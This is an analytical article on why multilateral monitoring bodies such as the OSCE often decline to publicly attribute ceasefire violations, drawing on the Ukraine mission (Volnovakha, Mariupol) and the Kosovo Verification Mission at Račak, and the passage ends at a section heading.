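# Why multilateral monitoring bodies often decline to publicly attribute violations

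## What it means for a monitoring body to name a violator

A monitoring body is an organisation or mission that several states have assigned to observe whether the parties to an agreement keep it. Some monitor ceasefires, and others inspect chemical plants or nuclear sites. Their reports often establish that a rule was broken without identifying who broke it. An attribution is a statement of which party carried out an act, and a body names a violator when it makes that statement publicly. Practice varies considerably between bodies, and even one mission may be more forthcoming about one attack than about another a few days earlier.

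For example, during the war in eastern Ukraine, a Grad rocket landed beside a civilian bus at a Ukrainian army checkpoint near the government-held town of Volnovakha on 13 January 2015. Grads are unguided rockets that crews fire in salvoes from a truck. Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, reached the site that day, and the OSCE (2015) reported 12 dead and 17 injured. The monitors later returned to examine five craters and fully analysed two, one of them ten metres from the side of the bus. Crater analysis works out the direction of fire from the shape of the hole and the scatter of fragments around it. In its daily report of 16 January, the OSCE (2015) said that every rocket had come from the north-north-east, but it did not say who had fired them.

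The Kyiv Post repeated the finding and added that the attack had come from separatist-held territory. The monitors could have added this too, since they identify which side controls each town in their daily reports.

### From the crater to the Security Council

A monitor has to make six separate claims before a hole in the road can lead to consequences for a government, and each claim requires its own evidence and authority.

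It is usually easiest to establish that an event happened. The monitors saw the bus and its shrapnel damage, and hospital staff confirmed the deaths. The monitors needed little more than permission to be there. The details are less certain. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *On Lithuania's initiative, UN Security Council condemns attack against civilians in Donbass* gives the death toll as 11, while the OSCE counted 12. In a note to one of its daily tables, the OSCE warned that details such as distance and weapon type were "not always necessarily precise".

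Finding a violation requires a written rule and someone entitled to apply it. The rule here was the Minsk Protocol, the ceasefire agreement of September 2014. Because a ceasefire binds both sides, a rocket attack breaches it whoever fired, so a monitor can report a violation without knowing who committed it. Other cases are less clear, and the OSCE cautioned that its table of ceasefire violations might include live-fire exercises and controlled detonations. In many missions, monitors do not decide whether an incident is a violation. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021), a report on workshops with practitioners, describes a division of labour in which monitors observe and report while the body overseeing them makes that decision. A violation of the laws of war is harder to establish. The bus had stopped at a military checkpoint, which is a lawful target, so a lawyer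 would want to know what the crew aimed at and what care they took to spare civilians, neither of which can be determined from a crater.

An origin statement is a factual claim about where a rocket came from, either a firing point or a stockpile, that does not say who fired it. Making one requires fresh craters and trained people, and sometimes the evidence is still insufficient. At one site in September 2021, the OSCE (2021) could assess neither the type of weapon nor the direction of fire. Even when monitors know the direction, they also need the distance to locate the firing point. At Volnovakha, the monitors published only the direction. Eleven days later, in the port city of Mariupol, they also identified the areas the rockets had come from and who controlled them, as quoted in the Kyiv Post.

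Control of the ground is strong evidence about who fired, but it isn't proof. To attribute the act to a particular armed group or unit, an investigator would want witnesses from the firing point, intercepted calls, footage of the launcher or a radar track of the rocket. Most of that evidence is across the front line, held by the people under suspicion. The radars also belonged to the belligerents. The day after the attack, the monitors saw what looked like a mortar-locating radar held by the Donetsk separatists, and a Russian general then proposed that all sides use such equipment under OSCE observation. A monitoring body also needs the authority to attribute violations, which has to come from its mandate, the text that sets out what it may do and report. Buchanan and colleagues distinguish monitoring from verification, in which a body also has the power to investigate alleged violations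 and in some cases to punish them.

Even if an investigator proved that separatists fired the rocket, whether a state is responsible would be a separate legal question. According to the International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. If an army unit had fired the rocket, attribution would be simple, because the acts of a state's organs count as acts of the state. Rebels are treated by default as private individuals, but their conduct is attributed to a foreign state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

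Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over an armed group for the group's acts to count as the state's. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support to the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it declined to attribute all of the contras' acts to the United States because general dependence and support were not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", though it was classifying a conflict and had no jurisdiction over states. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the Donetsk and Luhansk separatists had depended so completely on Russia that the law should treat them as Russian state organs from 11 May 2014. By that reasoning, the Volnovakha rocket attack eight months later was Russia's act if separatists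 fired the rocket. The judgment came ten and a half years after the attack, relied on a mass of evidence no patrol could have gathered, and examined only one side's conduct because the case was against Russia.

The last step is referral, in which a case passes to a body that can impose consequences. Referral adds no new fact about the rocket and depends on who has the power to act. The Strasbourg judgment went to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe and supervises how judgments are carried out (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). By then, Russia had left both the Council of Europe and the human rights convention. The UN Security Council, which can order sanctions, had taken up Volnovakha on the day of the attack, according to the Lithuanian ministry. Its members condemned the shelling in a press statement (Security Council Report, *SC/11733*)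 that asked for an objective investigation and for the perpetrators to be brought to justice, but did not name anyone as responsible.

### Who speaks, to whom, and how surely

People who argue over whether "the UN" or "the OSCE" blamed somebody are often talking about different parts of the organisation. Inspectors and monitors report what they found. The secretariat, the organisation's professional staff, can speak through its head. The governing body, a committee of member states that directs the organisation, is usually the part that makes a finding of non-compliance by vote, which is a formal decision that a party has broken its legal obligations. The difference was clear within a day or so of the Mariupol attack. The office of Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, condemned the rocket fire and the rebels' rejection of a ceasefire. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that Russia blocked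 a similar Security Council statement proposed by Britain.

The parties to a conflict also attribute violations, sometimes in the monitor's own publication. The OSCE report that gave the direction of fire at Volnovakha without naming a culprit also included a count of ceasefire violations for the preceding 24 hours, with 64 by the Ukrainian army and 74 by the armed groups. Those figures came from the Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination, which Ukrainian and Russian officers ran together, and the monitors presented them as the officers' account. Journalists also used the mission's data to attribute violations. *OSCE data*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, attributed nine of the 20 incidents in an OSCE summary to the Russian-backed side alone, based on where the monitors stood and whether the fire was incoming or outgoing.

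The audience matters too, because a body can name a violator in private without doing so in public. The OSCE marked its daily reports as meant for the media and the general public. One expert at the workshops that Buchanan and colleagues describe thought missions were better off with some "tactical ambiguity", so that the overseeing body could choose which violations to report publicly and when. Other bodies write for governments first. In a 12-page report to the Security Council, the Board of Peace, which oversees the American plan to end the war in Gaza, accused both Israel and Hamas of failing to meet their commitments. *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas for failure to end Gaza war* (Cornwell, 2026) says Reuters had seen the report. The accusation covers 13 months of conduct, which makes it a much broader claim than saying who fired one rocket.

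A monitoring body also needs a standard of proof, which sets how sure it must be before it states a conclusion. The European Court's judgment shows several standards in use for the war in Ukraine. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine asked whether an ordinary prudent observer would have reasonable grounds to conclude that the facts had occurred. The OSCE's third and fourth expert missions on the war also used "reasonable grounds to believe", which they took to mean that at least two credible primary sources had independently confirmed a fact. The Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt for its verdict, a higher standard than it had used when deciding whether to admit the case. It gave real weight to the facts the commission and the experts had collected, but drew its own legal conclusions.

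The same evidence can justify an accusation in one body but not in another. The OSCE's experts were asked to report on possible violations of the laws of war and offered legal conclusions about them, while its monitors at Volnovakha worked under a different mandate.

### Consent, consensus and the veto

Three rules of international politics limit all of this, whatever the evidence.

A monitoring body normally needs a state's consent to work on its territory, and where the state has lost control of some of that territory, monitors also need the cooperation of whoever controls it. They need this consent and cooperation throughout the mission, as well as at the start. The OSCE (2015) recorded that a joint investigation at Volnovakha could not begin until all sides agreed on drafting a protocol, with a security guarantee and free access for the Russian officers and the separatists. Such agreements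 do not always protect monitors. In June 2016, monitors came under mortar fire in the village of Vodiane during a visit they had arranged with the joint centre. Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission deems mortar attack on monitors in Vodiane intentional* reported that Alexander Hug, the mission's deputy head, saw reason to think the attack was not an accident.

Consensus means that a decision passes only if no member objects. The OSCE takes its decisions this way, and Russia and Ukraine are both members, so either could have blocked the renewal of the mission's mandate. All 15 members of the UN Security Council must likewise agree to a press statement. A Council resolution, which can impose sanctions, needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes it.

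In January 2015, the UN Security Council agreed by consensus on two press statements about attacks in Ukraine. Neither named a suspect, though each sponsor had an obvious one in mind. Lithuania, then on the Council, proposed the first, about the attack on a bus at Volnovakha. Nine days after that attack, shells hit a public transport stop in separatist-held Donetsk, and Russia proposed the second statement, TASS reported. The monitors had again published a direction of fire, the north-west, according to the Kyiv Post's *Eight dead bodies delivered to Donetsk morgues after bus stop attack*. The Council's *Security Council Press Statement on Killing of Civilians at Public Transport Stop* (2015) condemned the killing and called for an objective investigation, in terms very close to the Volnovakha text.

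States can try to avoid the problem by excluding a suspected violator from the body that attributes violations. In January 2026 the Coalition of the Willing, a group of states supporting Ukraine, planned a ceasefire monitoring system under American leadership and, beside it, a Special Commission to "address any breaches, attribute responsibility, and determine remedies". OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reported that representatives of the coalition would review the breaches, and it expected Russia to reject the arrangements as they stood. A commission without Russia could deliberate without Russian objections, but it could not count on Russian consent on the ground. *The consequences of the Paris Declaration*, published by PISM, another Polish institute, also predicted false-flag attacks, which one side stages to put the blame on the other. A commission with the power to attribute responsibility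 would be a natural target for them. A separate effort does include Russia. In November 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Украина, США и рф разработали механизм перемирия* (2026) that the Ukrainian, American and Russian militaries had drafted a document on monitoring a truce and recording violations.

### Six possible reasons for silence

Buchanan and colleagues recommend that negotiators settle in advance whether to publicise violations, in how much detail, and whether to attribute responsibility. A monitoring body's silence can therefore result from a choice made before any violation occurred. It can also have other causes, and several may operate at once. Six possible causes, each with a different prediction, are worth testing against the record.

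1. The mandate gives the body no authority to attribute, in which case silence should end when states rewrite the mandate.
2. The evidence is too weak to support a name, so that better access or instruments should produce more names.
3. Monitors need continued access and physical safety, and should grow more cautious the more they depend on the party they would accuse.
4. The body also mediates between the parties, and would be freer to speak if somebody else did the mediating.
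5. Member states can end the mandate or refuse to renew it, which should make a body most careful about the states whose agreement it needs.
6. Officials fear that publicity spreads violations, by persuading each side that the other is cheating, and if so they should be willing to tell the parties in private what they withhold from the public.

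## The OSCE in eastern Ukraine: counting ceasefire violations without assigning them

The monitors who measured the craters at Volnovakha belonged to the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine, an unarmed civilian mission that the OSCE ran from March 2014 until 2022. For most of that time it had about 1,400 staff, including about 800 monitors. It was the first OSCE field mission to publish daily reports, and it recorded more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021. The monitors recorded where they stood, what they saw or heard, and from which direction, but not which side had broken the ceasefire.

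### A mandate older than the ceasefire

On 21 March 2014, three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea, the OSCE's Permanent Council agreed to send the mission. The council decides by consensus, so Russia and Ukraine both consented. According to the OSCE's *A Peaceful Presence*, a study of the mission's first five years, the negotiations nearly collapsed several times, and foreign ministers and heads of state had to step in. The states disagreed most about where the monitors would work, and they got around this with deliberately ambiguous wording.

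The two tasks in the monitors' mandate that bear on blame were to "gather information and report on the security situation in the area of operation" and to "establish and report facts in response to specific incidents and reports of incidents" (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025, *Presence without Power*, a brief for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin). Their other tasks included facilitating dialogue on the ground and reporting any restriction on their own movements (Neukirch, 2014, in the OSCE's yearbook).

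The quoted wording neither mentions responsibility nor forbids attributing it, although Friedrich and Mackiewicz conclude that attribution lay outside the mandate. A monitor who could prove who fired a rocket would be establishing a fact in response to an incident. The OSCE ruled out attribution on the ground of impartiality. In its study, it writes that the mission should publish every relevant detail it could establish but could not "act as an arbiter or ascribe responsibility for particular incidents". The mission's silence on responsibility was therefore due at least as much to the OSCE's understanding of impartiality as to the text that the states had approved.

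The states also approved the mandate before the fighting in eastern Ukraine began, when there was no ceasefire to monitor and they expected a short mission. The language was broad enough to cover ceasefire monitoring later. Friedrich and Mackiewicz report that the states never updated it, largely because they feared that the 57 would not all agree a second time. They only renewed it, for six months at a time at first and for a year at a time from March 2015.

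### What the Minsk agreements left out

The ceasefire came from three documents that representatives of Ukraine, Russia and the OSCE signed in Minsk, Belarus: the Protocol of 5 September 2014, a Memorandum two weeks later and a Package of Measures on 12 February 2015. Two senior members of the armed groups initialled them in a personal capacity. Russia denied any direct part in the fighting and presented itself in the talks as a mediator. The participants never settled who the parties to the conflict were, so a monitor who wanted to name a violator would first have had to decide whether Russia could be one.

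According to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, the agreements defined neither a ceasefire violation nor the line of contact between the two sides. They used phrases such as "ban on firing" and "comprehensive ceasefire" without explaining them. The OSCE, however, says the Memorandum did establish a line, 482 kilometres long, but the signatories then disagreed about where it ran, especially after separatist forces pushed towards the railway junction of Debaltseve in early 2015. Both sides had to pull heavy weapons back to set distances from this line. They never gave the monitors a full list of the weapons they held, so the monitors could count those found too close to the line but could not verify that the rest had been withdrawn.

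The mission also had nobody to whom it could usefully report its findings. The closest thing to an overseeing body was the joint centre, where about 75 Russian and 75 Ukrainian officers served without clear terms of reference. The two contingents increasingly worked apart, each on its own side of the line, and the Russians left in December 2017. The OSCE regards the lack of a joint mechanism to assign responsibility as one of the main obstacles the mission faced, because those who broke the rules suffered few consequences "even when the SMM [the mission] provided clear evidence".

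### What went into a daily report

Patrols sent their notes to a reporting unit in Kyiv, which drafted the daily report and passed it to the OSCE secretariat in Vienna. The Chair, the member state that leads the organisation for a year at a time, then cleared every report before anyone outside saw it.

The monitors' reports were deliberately dry. On 11 August 2016, monitors in the government-held town of Avdiivka heard 25 explosions that they could not classify, along with many bursts of small-arms and machine-gun fire, three to five kilometres to the south and south-east. The entry included nothing else and did not identify whose positions lay there, though a reader with a map could guess.

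According to the mission's report covering 25 January 2015, a Ukrainian general told the monitors that artillery from the direction of separatist-held Horlivka had hit his army's positions near Debaltseve. The OSCE printed his account, including the names of the town and the group that held it, but added that the monitors had been unable to verify it. The report also included figures from the officers of the joint centre in Luhansk, who reported 79 ceasefire violations in one 24-hour period and 38 in the next, with no breakdown by side. On the outskirts of government-held Novoaidar, the monitors themselves saw what they took to be six Grad rockets leaving a point about five kilometres away. They recorded the time, distance and bearing, but not who had fired.

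The same report does name a responsible party in one place. It records that a Ukrainian army checkpoint near Toshkivka held a patrol for 35 minutes without explanation. The mission reported blocked patrols so often that it began to list them as a regular item. The mandate expressly required the monitors to report these incidents, and they could see the soldiers who stopped them. When the evidence was that direct, the mission seems to have had no objection in principle to identifying the side.

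### Why 1.5 million violations had no culprit

The OSCE gives the mission's yearly totals as 316,397 violations in 2016, 401,336 in 2017, 312,544 in 2018 and 299,633 in 2019. The mission counted explosions and bursts of fire, so one afternoon of shelling could add dozens. The OSCE describes the totals as indicative, and they were incomplete because the monitors could not be everywhere.

For most recorded violations, the evidence would not have been enough to identify the side responsible. In 2017 the monitors recorded an average of about 1,100 violations a day, while their patrols sent in at most 60 reports a day in total. They heard much of what they recorded rather than seeing it. The opposing trenches also moved closer together in the worst spots, and where two armies are a few hundred metres apart, the direction of a sound is weak evidence of which side made it.

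The mission acquired long-range drones in late 2014, and later thermal cameras and satellite images. In 2019, drones, mostly the long-range ones, spotted about half of the weapons that the monitors found in forbidden places. Both sides jammed the drones, and the mission lost nine long-range ones in its first five years. If a lack of evidence had been the only obstacle to attribution, the mission would probably have begun naming the responsible side as its equipment improved, at least for large or well-observed incidents. In its lessons from the period, the OSCE still advises future missions to report facts "without attributing blame".

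The monitors also depended on the people they would have been accusing. In May 2014, armed groups abducted two patrols, eight monitors in all, and held them for about a month. Less than three weeks after the last of them were released, Malaysia Airlines flight 17 was shot down over the same area, and the monitors had to negotiate with the armed groups for access to the wreckage. Their job there was to observe the site and bring in experts, while the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine jointly took on the criminal investigation. When an explosion destroyed a mission vehicle and killed its paramedic, Joseph Stone, in April 2017, the OSCE likewise asked outside forensic experts to investigate. According to the OSCE's summary of their findings, whoever laid the mine on a road that civilians used had broken the laws of war, but the summary does not identify who laid it.

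Mediation also gave the mission a reason not to assign violations. From 2015 its head, the Turkish diplomat Ertuğrul Apakan, also co-ordinated the working group in Minsk where Ukrainian and Russian officials negotiated security arrangements, with separatist representatives invited to attend. Between 2017 and 2019, his monitors arranged and monitored 2,743 local truces, known as "windows of silence", so that engineers could repair water, gas and power lines. For each truce, the mission needed commanders on both sides to take its calls.

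Any one state could also block the renewal of the mission's mandate. Verjee and Sticher, in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, an article based on their research into the mission, attribute its silence partly to a weak mandate and partly to its need for the approval of every state concerned, including Russia. The mission avoided assigning direct responsibility in order to keep that approval. Some governments asked the monitors to blame somebody directly, while others thought they were paying more attention to one side of the line than to the other. An OSCE monitor can still name a violator under the consensus rule, as the head of the organisation's earlier mission in Kosovo did.

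These causes are difficult to separate because all of them were present throughout. The OSCE concedes that action against violations was rare even "when the responsibility for violations was clear". In at least some cases, then, lack of evidence was not the reason no violator was named.

### Mariupol, 24 January 2015

The mission came closest to naming a violator at Mariupol, a government-held port on the Sea of Azov that was attacked 11 days after the bus at Volnovakha. This account is based on the OSCE's incident report, dated the day of the Mariupol attack.

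At about 09:15, monitors in the city heard a 35-second barrage of rockets coming in from the north-east. Twenty minutes later they learned from the joint centre and others that it had hit the area around Olimpiiska Street, about 8.5 kilometres north-east of the city centre and 400 metres from a Ukrainian army checkpoint. They arrived at 10:20 and saw seven dead adults, burning cars, and damage to homes, shops, a school and an open market over an area of 1.6 by 1.1 kilometres. In a nine-storey block, the windows facing north-east had shattered. The monitors counted 19 rocket strikes and were certain there were more. Four hospitals and the emergency service told them at least 20 people had died and 75 were injured. By the next day the media were reporting 30 dead and 102 injured.

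The monitors then analysed the craters and found that they had been made by Grad rockets, the type used at Volnovakha, and heavier Uragan rockets. The Grads had come from the area of Oktyabr, 19 kilometres to the north-east, and the Uragans from the area of Zaichenko, 15 kilometres to the east. The monitors wrote that both areas were "controlled by the 'Donetsk People's Republic'", the separatist authority. They called these findings an initial assessment. At 13:02 and 13:21 they heard more salvoes from the east and saw smoke above another Ukrainian checkpoint nearby.

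This statement gives the rockets' origin and notes who controlled the territory, which is one step short of attribution. A Russian army battery could have fired from the same fields as the separatists, and the craters in Mariupol cannot show which of them did, though readers will naturally conclude that it was the separatists.

The UN Secretary-General's office went further and criticised the rebels by name, though Russia kept the Security Council from issuing a statement. According to the mission's report for the following day, some 150 people gathered in Kharkiv to commemorate the victims and then marched to the Russian consulate. Russia's legal responsibility depends on its relationship with the separatists, which the European Court of Human Rights did not settle until 2025.

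### Why the monitors could say so much that day

At Mariupol, the monitors faced few of the difficulties they met elsewhere. They were already in the city, heard the rockets arrive, and reached the scene within 65 minutes. The Ukrainian government held the area, and nothing in the monitors' account suggests that anyone obstructed them. They had many fresh craters to examine, and the direction they inferred from the craters matched the sound of the barrage and the broken windows, at least for the Grads.

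Distance also made attribution easier. The report does not explain how the monitors arrived at 15 and 19 kilometres, but the usual method is to estimate the angle at which a rocket came down and compare it with the known performance of that type. The result can be inaccurate, but at long range a moderate error probably still leaves the firing point on the same side's territory. At Avdiivka, where the trenches were close together, even a small error could move the firing point across the line.

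Volnovakha is a useful comparison with Mariupol because the mandate, the mission and the type of rocket were the same, and the bus was also on government-held ground. The monitors at Volnovakha fully analysed only two craters and published a direction without a distance. Their evidence was weaker, but they could still have said who controlled the land to the north-north-east, and they did not. The scale of the attack on Mariupol, and the fact that it hit a residential district, may have made the OSCE's leadership more willing to be explicit, though the two reports do not show whether it did. The mandate cannot explain the difference, since its wording did not change between 13 and 24 January.

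The Mariupol report pointed plainly at the separatists as the source of the fire. Seven weeks later, on 12 March 2015, the member states extended the mission's mandate by consensus, lengthened its term to a year and authorised up to 1,000 monitors, double the previous target of 500. Russia could have blocked the decision but didn't. This is only weak evidence that frankness does not endanger a mission, because the parties had signed the Package of Measures in the meantime and Russia had its own reasons for wanting a monitored ceasefire on those terms.

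### Who used the data to assign blame

Although the mission refused to assign blame, delegations at the OSCE argued fiercely over its daily reports and quoted them to accuse one another. Verjee and Sticher write that Western governments mostly condemned violations by the separatists, while Russia and its allies focused on those by Ukraine. Both groups could do this without contradicting the monitors. In Verjee and Sticher's view, this weakened the pressure on both sides, because criticism from a violator's allies, though rare, carries more weight than criticism from its opponents.

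Russia was especially persistent in raising individual violations. Former participants in the talks told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that Russian officials did so at every level, including in telephone calls between heads of state, when technical staff should have handled these matters. This took time away from the political questions and supported Russia's complaint that Ukraine was failing to comply.

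The mission gave a position, a bearing and usually the name of whoever held the nearest town, and journalists had to combine these to draw their own conclusions about who was responsible. The data gave accusers only limited support. Even the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which had a strong incentive to blame the Russian-backed side, attributed fewer than half of the incidents it examined to that side alone.

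### Would naming the violator have helped?

Verjee and Sticher call the mission's failure to attribute violations a fundamental weakness, and they argue that ambiguity about who broke a ceasefire encourages the parties to cheat. Friedrich and Mackiewicz are more cautious. They accept that attribution is often uncertain and not always useful, but argue that it could have helped in this case because there was no other penalty for breaking the ceasefire. They quote an earlier article in which Verjee concedes that naming the violator would probably have made the mission's work harder, but argues that it might have signalled to the belligerents that violations had consequences.

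The contrary view is that assigning blame is the wrong job for monitors. In a report for the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources, Buchanan and colleagues consider monitoring better suited to building confidence and keeping channels open than to policing violations. The OSCE's experience gives this view some support. The windows of silence, which made 278 repair projects possible between 2017 and 2019, depended on working relations with both armies. Apakan said the constant presence of monitors "appears to have" reduced shelling near populated areas. If the mission had publicly accused one side every day, that side's commanders might have been less willing to stop firing for repairs.

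The disagreement is largely about whether naming violators would have changed the parties' behavior, and there is some evidence on this. The sides regularly recommitted to the ceasefire, for Easter, the harvest, the start of the school year or Christmas, and each time the monitors recorded a drop in violations followed by a gradual return. The OSCE concludes that both sides could hold their fire when their leaders wanted them to. One of Friedrich and Mackiewicz's interviewees said that Russia would often step up the fighting just before a round of talks. If so, the shooting was an instrument of policy, and the governments concerned already knew who was responsible. Public attribution would then have been useful only to outsiders who could put pressure on the violators.

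Outsiders, however, did little with the information they had. A former member of the mission told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that the number of recorded violations made no difference without a political response. Both studies recommend naming violators and imposing consequences, but the record supports the need for consequences more strongly. Attribution would probably have had the smaller benefit of making it harder for each government to cite only the violations that suited it. This can't be checked against the mission's own history, because the mission never tried attribution.

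Friedrich and Mackiewicz also criticise monitoring itself. They argue that the mission helped to stabilise a violent status quo and let governments feel that they had dealt with the conflict. They also say that states kept sending more monitors to make up for not having decided what to do with the findings.

### The end of the mission

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 stopped the patrols, and the mission withdrew hastily. On 31 March the Permanent Council failed to reach consensus on an extension, which Friedrich and Mackiewicz write that Russia opposed. Interfax's *OSCE decides to shut down Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2022) reports that the OSCE announced on 29 April that it would close the mission. By then, some of the mission's Ukrainian employees were in detention in Russian-occupied areas, and another had died in Russian shelling in Kharkiv.

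If the mission avoided naming violators to keep Russia's consent, the policy worked for eight years, in that Russia agreed to every renewal. It did not protect the mission once Russia had decided on a larger war. It also did not keep the local staff safe, and they had fewer means of leaving than their foreign colleagues.

### Plans for a new ceasefire, 2025 to 2026

As of early December 2026, Ukraine has no general ceasefire to monitor, and plans for one have changed several times. Those who studied the old mission want the next one to be free to speak publicly. Verjee and Sticher (2025) ask for explicit authority to report publicly on violations, "including attribution whenever possible". They also propose a joint commission in which officers from both sides could deal with minor breaches directly. Friedrich and Mackiewicz instead emphasize a written definition of a violation and economic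 sanctions that return automatically once violations pass an agreed threshold.

The Paris Declaration of 6 January 2026 went furthest towards attribution because the Coalition of the Willing planned a Special Commission alongside the monitors. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the coalition "will also be represented" in this commission, which leaves open who else would sit on it, though OSW read it as a body of coalition representatives. Pointing to the OSCE mission, PISM doubted that the commission would achieve much, arguing that unless the United States guaranteed clear sanctions, Russia would go on violating any truce.

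Military negotiators have worked on the gap that the Minsk agreements left. In early 2026, Ukrainian, Russian and American officers met in Geneva and agreed on key definitions and what would count as a violation, according to Kyiv Post's *Americans Will Have a Key Role in Monitoring*, which relied on a source who had spoken to CNN. President Zelensky said that a draft on monitoring was nearly complete. By November the three militaries had drafted a document on monitoring a truce and recording violations. Neither account mentions anyone responsible for attributing violations to a side. These arrangements would be a considerable improvement on Minsk, but a future mission could still count violations without saying who committed them.

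The political plans became vaguer over the year. At a meeting in Berlin on 19 November 2026, the leaders of Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Ukraine listed what security guarantees for Ukraine "could include", where the Paris text had used "will". The German government's *Joint Statement* (2026) still lists the American-led monitoring mechanism, now as "proposed", but does not mention the Special Commission or attributing responsibility. The leaders also called on Russia to accept a narrower truce covering energy for the winter.

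Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November without a breakthrough, according to Fenbert (2026) in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*. There is no date for another round. Ukraine's allies have since agreed on a format for wider negotiations, with one working group on ceasefire monitoring. Russia has not accepted it, according to Nowakowsky (2026) in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*, which summarises a Politico report.

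The European Union is also preparing a "snapback" that would let it restore sanctions immediately if Russia violated an agreement. This is close to what Friedrich and Mackiewicz recommended, and it would make attribution unavoidable, because someone would have to decide that a violation had occurred and that Russia had committed it. Nowakowsky does not mention who would decide. The EU could do so itself, using the monitors' reports as governments used the OSCE's, or wait for a finding from a commission that does not yet exist.

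## The OSCE in Kosovo: the Račak killings and a monitor who named the perpetrator

Fifteen years before the OSCE sent monitors to Ukraine, the head of its mission in Kosovo held a press conference and accused the host government of a massacre. Kosovo was then a province of Serbia, within the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an Albanian guerrilla force, was fighting the Yugoslav army and the Serbian police for independence.

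### An agreement under threat of air strikes

The Kosovo Verification Mission came out of a deal between the US envoy Richard Holbrooke and the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. On 13 October 1998 Holbrooke announced that the deal could prevent NATO air strikes on Serbian targets (RFE/RL, 1998). Three days later the Yugoslav foreign minister and the OSCE's chairman signed the detailed agreement. On 25 October the OSCE's Permanent Council set up the mission for one year.

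The agreement, published by the OSCE (1998), allowed up to 2,000 unarmed verifiers and gave them freedom of movement throughout Kosovo at all times. They were to verify that all parties complied with Security Council Resolution 1199, which demanded a ceasefire, and to investigate reports of violations. Their head had to report "non-compliance or lack of full cooperation from any side". Reporting a side's non-compliance is hard without naming the side, so this wording came much closer to requiring attribution than the Ukraine mission's instruction to establish facts. The agreement listed the OSCE, the Security Council and "other organizations" as recipients of the reports, with copies to the Yugoslav authorities, but did not mention the press.

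Yugoslavia had no vote in the OSCE, which had suspended it in 1992. But the agreement gave the mission diplomatic status under the Vienna Convention, which protects diplomats from arrest and lets the host state expel any of them without giving a reason.

The OSCE chose William Walker, an American diplomat, to lead the mission.

### Račak, 15 to 18 January 1999

Račak was an Albanian village about a kilometre from the police station in Štimlje. In the week before the killings, the KLA ambushed two police patrols in the area and killed four policemen. The Kosovo Verification Mission's *Special Report* (1999) describes the first ambush as well prepared, with camouflaged positions for up to 15 men. From 12 January the verifiers saw more army tanks and artillery around Štimlje.

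On the morning of 15 January the security forces attacked. *Prosecutor v. Vlastimir Djordjevic* (2011), a judgment of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), gives the fullest account. Verifiers on the heights watched tanks and anti-aircraft guns fire into the village while police searched it house by house, and saw no fire coming out. A patrol of verifiers got in late that afternoon and found one dead man and five wounded people. Residents said that the security forces had taken about 20 men away. The police insisted that the patrol leave, and the patrol drove the wounded to hospital before dark.

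The monitors went back at seven the next morning. In a gully near the village they found more than 20 men, many of them shot in the head at close range. Walker arrived at about one o'clock, when journalists were already there and pressing him to speak. He made a statement on the spot and held a press conference in Pristina that evening, where he called the killings a massacre and a crime against humanity, though he said he was no lawyer. "Nor do I hesitate to accuse the government security forces of responsibility", he added. He also demanded the names of everyone who had ordered or taken part in the operation.

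The mission issued its special report on 17 January. The report found evidence of arbitrary detention, extra-judicial killing and mutilation by the army and the police, and put the death toll at 45. The mission's own teams had confirmed 36 of the dead, and other international observers reported nine more. The report shows signs of haste, as its summary reports one female victim while Walker's statement, printed a few pages later, reports three women.

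A Yugoslav investigating judge, Danica Marinković, was trying to reach the village at the same time. On 17 January Walker's deputy, the British general Karol John Drewienkiewicz, told her he could not guarantee her safety if she went in with a large police escort. She went anyway and turned back under fire. On 18 January she entered with the police and found 40 bodies in the mosque, where villagers had carried them. The police took the bodies to Pristina for autopsy.

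### Belgrade's order and what became of it

That day Yugoslavia declared Walker *persona non grata* and gave him 48 hours to leave. Its UN envoy, Vladislav Jovanović, sent the Security Council the order and the government's version of events in *Letter dated 18 January 1999 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (1999). By this account, police had gone to arrest a terrorist group, came under attack from trenches and bunkers, and killed several dozen fighters, most of them in KLA uniform. The government objected that Walker had visited the village without informing it and had tried to "monopolize the interpretation of developments". It held that only Yugoslav authorities could establish the facts and that the verifiers' job was to observe them doing so.

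The same letter promised continued cooperation with the mission, so Belgrade was trying to remove Walker while keeping the agreement. On 19 January the UN Security Council condemned the massacre and took note of Walker's statement that Yugoslav security forces were responsible. It also deplored the order against him and called on Belgrade to rescind it, according to the United Nations (1999). A day or two later the OSCE's chairman, the Norwegian foreign minister Knut Vollebaek, met Milošević, who called Walker's report a fabrication. Vollebaek still persuaded him to let Walker stay, and Walker kept his post.

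Russia had to agree to this statement, as it did to the two on Ukraine in January 2015 that named no suspect. The members could note Walker's accusation without making the charge themselves. Russia had far more at stake in Ukraine, though, and would probably have blocked similar wording there.

The mission does not seem to have lost access because of Walker's accusation. Police had already kept verifiers out of the area on 15 January, before he made it. On 29 January, after police killed 25 people, most of them KLA members, in a farm compound at Rogovo, Drewienkiewicz had to wait for a Yugoslav judge to finish inspecting the scene, but he then got in. The threat of air strikes probably protected the mission, because Belgrade would have broken the agreement that had held off NATO if it had expelled the verifiers.

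### What the Finnish forensic team could answer

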